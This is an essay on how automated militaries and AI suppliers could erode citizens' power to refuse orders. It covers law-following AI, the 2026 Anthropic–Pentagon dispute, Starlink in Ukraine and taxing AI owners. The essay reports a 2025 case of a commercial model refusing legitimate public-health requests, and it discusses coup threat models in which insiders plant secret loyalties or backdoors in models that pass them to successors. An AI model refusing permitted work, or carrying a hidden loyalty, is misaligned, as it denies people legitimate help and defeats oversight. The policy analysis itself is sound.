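Engineers who can build machines that obey may also be able to make them refuse some orders. Forethought recommends more work on law-following AI, which would give governments systems trained to follow the law and not just instructions. A less ambitious rule would only bar these systems from helping anyone undermine the constitution.

These proposals would restore a way for orders to be refused, and in some ways machines could do this better than soldiers. Fear of a court martial would not deter them, and they need not share soldiers' prejudices against a minority. They would also refuse reliably, whereas the legislators in Seoul had to hope that the soldiers would hold back.

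But machines that follow the law protect people only as well as the law does. Yoon's declaration violated South Korea's constitution, so a law-following force might have declined to act on it. China's government declared martial law under its own rules in 1989, so a law-following machine would probably have obeyed the order that General Xu Qinxian refused. This safeguard could help defend a democracy, but it offers little to people under a dictator who writes the laws. Forethought lists other unsolved problems, including which laws the machines should follow and how they should decide that an action is likely to break one.

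A government could also deceive such machines with false reports of a violent uprising, as Chinese officers deceived their soldiers. Or it could replace the software, which might take minutes instead of the two weeks China's leaders needed to find other troops. So it matters who can change the machines' instructions, and whether anyone else can check what software they are running.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if such checks become possible, countries could sign treaties that visibly bind their automated armies. A government might make promises to its own citizens in the same way, for instance by installing police machines that would not act against a sitting parliament. This would help solve the commitment problem. But in Ticchi and Vindigni's model, elites grant the vote partly because soldiers would not believe a promise of money, so a ruler whose machines could guarantee that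 promise might never need to offer the vote.

### Dividing control and keeping people involved

Forethought also proposes requiring several people to approve the use of autonomous force. If everyone on a list has to agree, and each refuses independently with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* people blocks an order is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If an order needs every signatory's approval and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing, one signatory blocks it 10 percent of the time, five block it 41 percent of the time and twenty 88 percent. A few people with vetoes could therefore restrain a government more than thousands of riflemen, because a rifleman who refuses removes only one rifle. But if a ruler picks twenty loyalists who each have a 1 percent chance of refusing, they block the order only 18 percent of the time. To prevent this, the signatories need to owe their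 jobs to different institutions, such as the presidency, the courts and the opposition.

Splitting control of weapons among officers can stop one of them from acting alone, but it would do little to stop a rogue head of government. For example, at least two officers have to act together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile, but the president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement.

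Limiting how much autonomous force one person can command is another way to restore people's power to refuse orders. If each officer could control at most ten machines, a plotter would need 1,000 willing officers to use a force of 10,000. Requiring a human decision before each use of force would do less, because a handful of loyal people could make all the decisions.

Geofencing, which stops a machine from working in certain places, could keep military robots out of the country's own cities. The government would then still need human police to clear protesters from a square, which would preserve some of the threat of revolt as well as the possibility that police refuse orders. Geofencing would suit the United States better than Ukraine, which has to defend itself on its own territory. A leader who could lift the restriction in an emergency could also declare an emergency in order to use the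 robots at home.

Other proposals would strengthen votes and courts. Forethought wants governments to keep complete records of how they use AI, and wants automatic systems to report suspicious activity to legislators or judges. It also wants officials in secret agencies to be free to take their concerns to Congress. The records of AI use could expose preparations for a coup in time to stop it, but a court would still need somebody to enforce its ruling.

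Drutman and Mounk would redistribute wealth early, before the owners of machines become powerful enough to block it. They hope a large middle class would make only moderate demands, giving elites less reason to turn against democracy. This would reduce elites' incentive to repress people, but it would not restore any check on repression. The plan also requires voters to win a fight with the rich soon, while they still have the leverage.

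None of these measures would restore the quid pro quo mechanism, which requires a continuing need for large numbers of soldiers. No country would choose to keep depending on so many soldiers if its enemies did not.

The same rivalry will make governments reluctant to limit their armed forces. Forethought accepts that safeguards could slow the adoption of AI and prefers those that reduce military strength only slightly. It also notes that the American government could withdraw the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons at any time. Congress could put limits into its annual defence bill. Limits on domestic use should be the easiest to defend in Congress, because keeping riot police human does not help a foreign army.

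## Citizens' leverage over the companies that own the AI

A government that replaces its soldiers with machines still depends on the machines' suppliers. Drones and robots need chips, the models that steer them need updates as enemies change their methods, and somebody has to run the networks that carry their orders. The power to refuse to cooperate, which many conscripts once shared, could therefore pass to AI owners, the companies and people who control the models, chips and software. This would help ordinary people only if AI owners can resist a government and citizens have some way to influence what AI owners refuse to do.

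### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused a demand from the Pentagon, and the government punished it. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the terms for military use ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

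Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies, for example, can lawfully buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and could use a model to turn millions of them into a file on each person.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's name for the secretary of defense), gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. As the court noted, he would be treating the company as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential in the second.

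Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed within a week, under two laws. Anthropic feared that the measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, while its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Its lawyer argued that a government unhappy with a model can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Few companies can afford to lose every customer that also sells to the military, so that threat makes it harder to refuse on principle than the risk of losing one contract does.

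Two courts then ruled differently. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

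On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that anyone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

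On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude still stood.

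### How much a supplier can refuse

Anthropic could decline to sign a contract but could not stop a military operation. The evidence before Lin showed that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce.

A supplier has more power over the next version of its AI than over the one it has already delivered. The appeals majority thought this mattered because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." But an army can keep using last year's model for months, while the tank crews who changed sides during the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow affected the outcome within days. A company that withholds updates could therefore weaken a government in a long war but do almost nothing to stop a coup.

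Training can also make a model refuse by itself. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, worried about this after the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, when Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether Claude had played a part. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes Michael asking what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight". Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the raid. But Michael's worry had some basis, because in 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from America's public health agency until Anthropic fixed the problem. Unlike soldiers, who refuse individually, all copies of a model can refuse for the same reason at the same moment.

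The easiest way for a government to escape this dependence is to have several suppliers. OpenAI, a rival developer, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Elon Musk's company xAI also got access to classified systems. Michael told an interviewer that he wanted all the companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy". If any one of *n* suppliers will do, and each refuses independently with probability *r*, the government goes without only if they all refuse, which has probability

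*r*ⁿ.

With *r* at one half, a single supplier would leave the government without a model 50 percent of the time, but four suppliers would do so only about 6 percent of the time. Adding interchangeable suppliers makes it less likely that refusals will stop the government, whereas adding people who must approve an order makes it more likely. The calculation also assumes that suppliers decide independently. This presumably overstates the chance that all of them would refuse, since a company that has just watched the government punish a rival is less likely to refuse.

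Replacing Claude was much slower than finding another company willing to sign. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove it, and the military kept using it in the war with Iran. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on many prompts and workflows built with Claude. Any replacement also had to pass security reviews, and an expert quoted in Scientific American says even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Three weeks after the break, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026), the Pentagon chose Maven as its main AI system, which shifted some of its dependence from Anthropic to Palantir.

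Suppliers that nobody can replace have more leverage than model developers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. But chips already delivered keep working for years, so either company could limit the growth of a robot army much more easily than it could disable an existing one.

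Citizens may have reason not to want AI owners to hold a veto. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the appeals case, argues that a company cannot expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." He thinks those accountable to the public should set the terms of war. This is a serious objection, since nobody elected Amodei. It is weaker for surveillance of the public, because citizens being watched may be less able to hold those watching them to account. Anthropic's two restrictions would have protected ordinary people, but its managers chose them, and other managers could choose differently.

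### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine has depended on Elon Musk's choices since the first days of the Russian invasion, when his company SpaceX switched on its Starlink satellite internet service there. Ukrainian units came to use it to communicate and steer drones. In September 2022, Ukraine asked Musk to extend coverage so that naval drones could attack Russian ships near Crimea. He refused, and later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In October he said the company could not keep paying for the service indefinitely, then changed his mind a day later.

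SpaceX, unlike Anthropic, can cut off a user immediately and remotely because it runs the network itself. In early 2026 it blocked terminals that Ukraine had not registered, which cut off Russian troops who had been using smuggled ones. A company could do the same to an automated force that ran on the company's own computers. It would have less control over a force that ran on copies installed in government data centres, which would be closer to the Pentagon's position with Anthropic.

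Ukraine also had little power to punish a refusal. It could not threaten SpaceX's other business, and no other satellite network came close to replacing Starlink. The Pentagon made the arrangement more secure in 2023 by signing a contract for the service, but Ukraine then depended on Washington as well. Ukrainians could vote out only their own government, which controlled neither Musk nor the Pentagon.

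### Companies that help someone seize power

AI owners might go beyond refusing a government's orders and seize power themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a state, including an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly deploy systems that are loyal only to him. Somebody inside a company could build a secret loyalty into a model. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

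Secret loyalties are the most distinctive of these dangers, because a model that helps to build its successors could pass its loyalty on to them. Nobody knows how well tests would detect a secret loyalty. Even if a government tested a model before using it, as the Pentagon does with Claude, it could not be sure how the model would behave during a coup.

The Pentagon raised a version of this fear in its case against Anthropic, where Michael's memorandum mentioned hidden biases and backdoors. Lin found nothing in the record to support it. The worry is still reasonable in general, and it applies as much to cooperative suppliers as to one that argues about its contract, because a company that planned to betray the government would have every reason to sign whatever the Pentagon offered.

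Davidson and his coauthors recommend that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, that companies strengthen their internal security, and that several institutions share access to the most powerful systems. Sharing access would stop a company from keeping these capabilities to itself, and including legislatures and courts would stop the head of government from doing the same. The proposals would be hard to enforce on an unwilling government, but outsiders can check whether they are followed, which is an advantage over relying on a company's conscience.

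### What people can withhold from AI owners

Only employees can withhold their labour from AI companies, and most people do not work for one. Employee protests have sometimes succeeded. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon project that then used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued with other contractors. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

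The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic during the dispute. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, but the deal went ahead. Skilled staff have more leverage when they act together and have somewhere else to go. OpenAI's staff had both advantages in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave and the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed. But they used their leverage to keep their boss, and a company's employees do not necessarily want what the public wants. Employees will also have less work to withhold if AI takes over much of the research.

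Customers can leave more easily than employees can. After OpenAI's deal, some people cancelled ChatGPT, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app store. OpenAI soon added wording against domestic surveillance to its contract. Boycotts like this work because people can switch to a rival, so they can move business from one AI owner to another but put little pressure on AI owners as a group. They are also much less effective against a company that sells mainly to governments.

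Writers, artists and others whose work is used to train AI have limited leverage over the companies that build it. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies it had downloaded. But the judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was lawful, so authors had no general right to refuse. Withdrawing data now also doesn't remove what existing models have learned from it.

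Local communities have a stronger position because data centres need land and electricity. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that residents had helped to block or delay by early 2025. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre, but the developer then pursued the project outside the city limits. Only a national government, or several acting together, can limit how many data centres a company builds.

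Citizens still have far more influence over AI owners through their governments than as workers or customers. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though much of the industry wanted the ban. A month later, however, investors and executives announced a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict regulation. But citizens would lose their influence through government if automated armies and police let the government ignore them.

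Citizens need a state strong enough to tax and regulate AI owners, but as the Anthropic case shows, a state that strong can also force those owners to drop restrictions that protect citizens. Courts were the main obstacle to such pressure in 2026, and they disagreed with one another.

### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI could do to rich countries what oil has done to many poor ones. People get education and healthcare from their governments partly because governments depend on taxes from people's work, and companies pay and train workers because they need them. A ruler with oil can rely on oil revenue instead. If AI does most of the work, Drago and Laine expect both governments and companies to lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. They propose spreading the technology widely, building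 AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions before the need for workers declines.

There is good evidence that oil helps autocrats. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil states were 50 percent more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers. He traces much of the pattern to the 1970s, when governments nationalized their oil industries and began to collect profits that had gone to foreign companies. But in 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make governments more autocratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that studying such a long period hides the effect, because it appears only after nationalization.

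If Ross is right about the 1970s, who receives the money matters a great deal. American AI profits go to private companies, so the government still has to tax somebody. That makes it more like Saudi Arabia before nationalization than after. A government that took over its AI companies, or lived mainly on taxes from three or four of them, would be closer to an oil state. Citizens would therefore have reason to worry about such a policy, even though many of them might support it.

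The effect of oil also depends on when a country finds it. Norway had long been a democracy with strong unions and honest officials when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it stayed a democracy. Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei found in 2016 that resource windfalls had no effect on the political systems of democracies but made some autocracies harsher. So oil seems to preserve autocracies far more than it destroys democracies, which should reassure people in democracies more than people in China.

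But oil never made Norwegians' work unnecessary. They continued to fish, teach and build ships, and most of their income still came from work other than producing oil. Among oil states, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closest to having an economy that runs without its citizens' work. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population there and do most of the jobs. Citizens live well without meaningful votes. The economy would collapse without the foreigners, but they have few rights because the state can deport them one at a time. The Gulf thus gives reason to fear that citizens can lose political leverage, but not that rulers will stop looking after them. This is only partly reassuring, since a few hundred thousand citizens cost much less to look after than a few hundred million.

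### Taxing AI owners

Governments in rich countries get about half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, most of which people pay out of their wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that if machines did most of the work, governments could at first rely mainly on taxing what people consume. Later, AI systems might use a growing share of the economy's output to build more AI systems. Taxes on human consumption would then miss most of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems themselves.

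Korinek and Lockwood compare that later tax to harvesting a forest. Whatever the public takes now stops growing, so a patient public takes little at first. Suppose AI capital grows by 10 percent a year, and the public can take $5 billion now or leave it invested and take about $13 billion in ten years. If people discount the future by 4 percent a year, the later sum is worth $8.8 billion to them today, so they should wait. At 15 percent, it is worth only $3.2 billion, so they should take the $5 billion now.

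This simplified calculation assumes that the public will still be able to collect the tax in ten years. Suppose instead that each year brings a 10 percent chance that AI owners become powerful enough to block it for good. The chance of collecting falls to 35 percent, and the later sum is worth about $3.1 billion even to patient people. Because of this commitment problem, they should take the $5 billion now if the yearly risk is above about 5.5 percent.

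Supporters of such a tax would need a persuasive argument. They could use the compensatory argument, which helped to justify taxes on the rich in the world wars, but voters would have to believe that the state has given AI owners an unfair advantage. As evidence, supporters could cite Virginia, which gave up more than $900 million in one year through a sales tax exemption for data centres, and the many other states with similar exemptions. Military contracts and the right to train on other people's writing could also count as advantages. Anthropic would be a poor example of a favoured company, because the government spent much of 2026 trying to exclude it from government business.

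Experiments suggest that job losses alone will not persuade people to support more redistribution. In a 2019 study, Baobao Zhang told Americans about forecasts of automation, and they came to expect more job losses but did not change their views on redistribution. Karen Jeffrey (2021) found in a British experiment that people supported more redistribution when the message presented automation's effects as unfair. This fits the survey experiments on taxing the rich, in which examples of state favouritism raised support for progressive taxes. But a voter who resents a tax exemption may just want to abolish it, without supporting wider redistribution.

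The argument would also be less powerful than it was in 1918, when everyone could see who had died in the war and who had profited from it. People who lose their jobs to AI may blame a manager, a recession or foreign competition, and many of them will own shares in AI companies through their pensions.

A public fund that owned part of the AI companies might last longer than a tax that each new parliament could cut. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.
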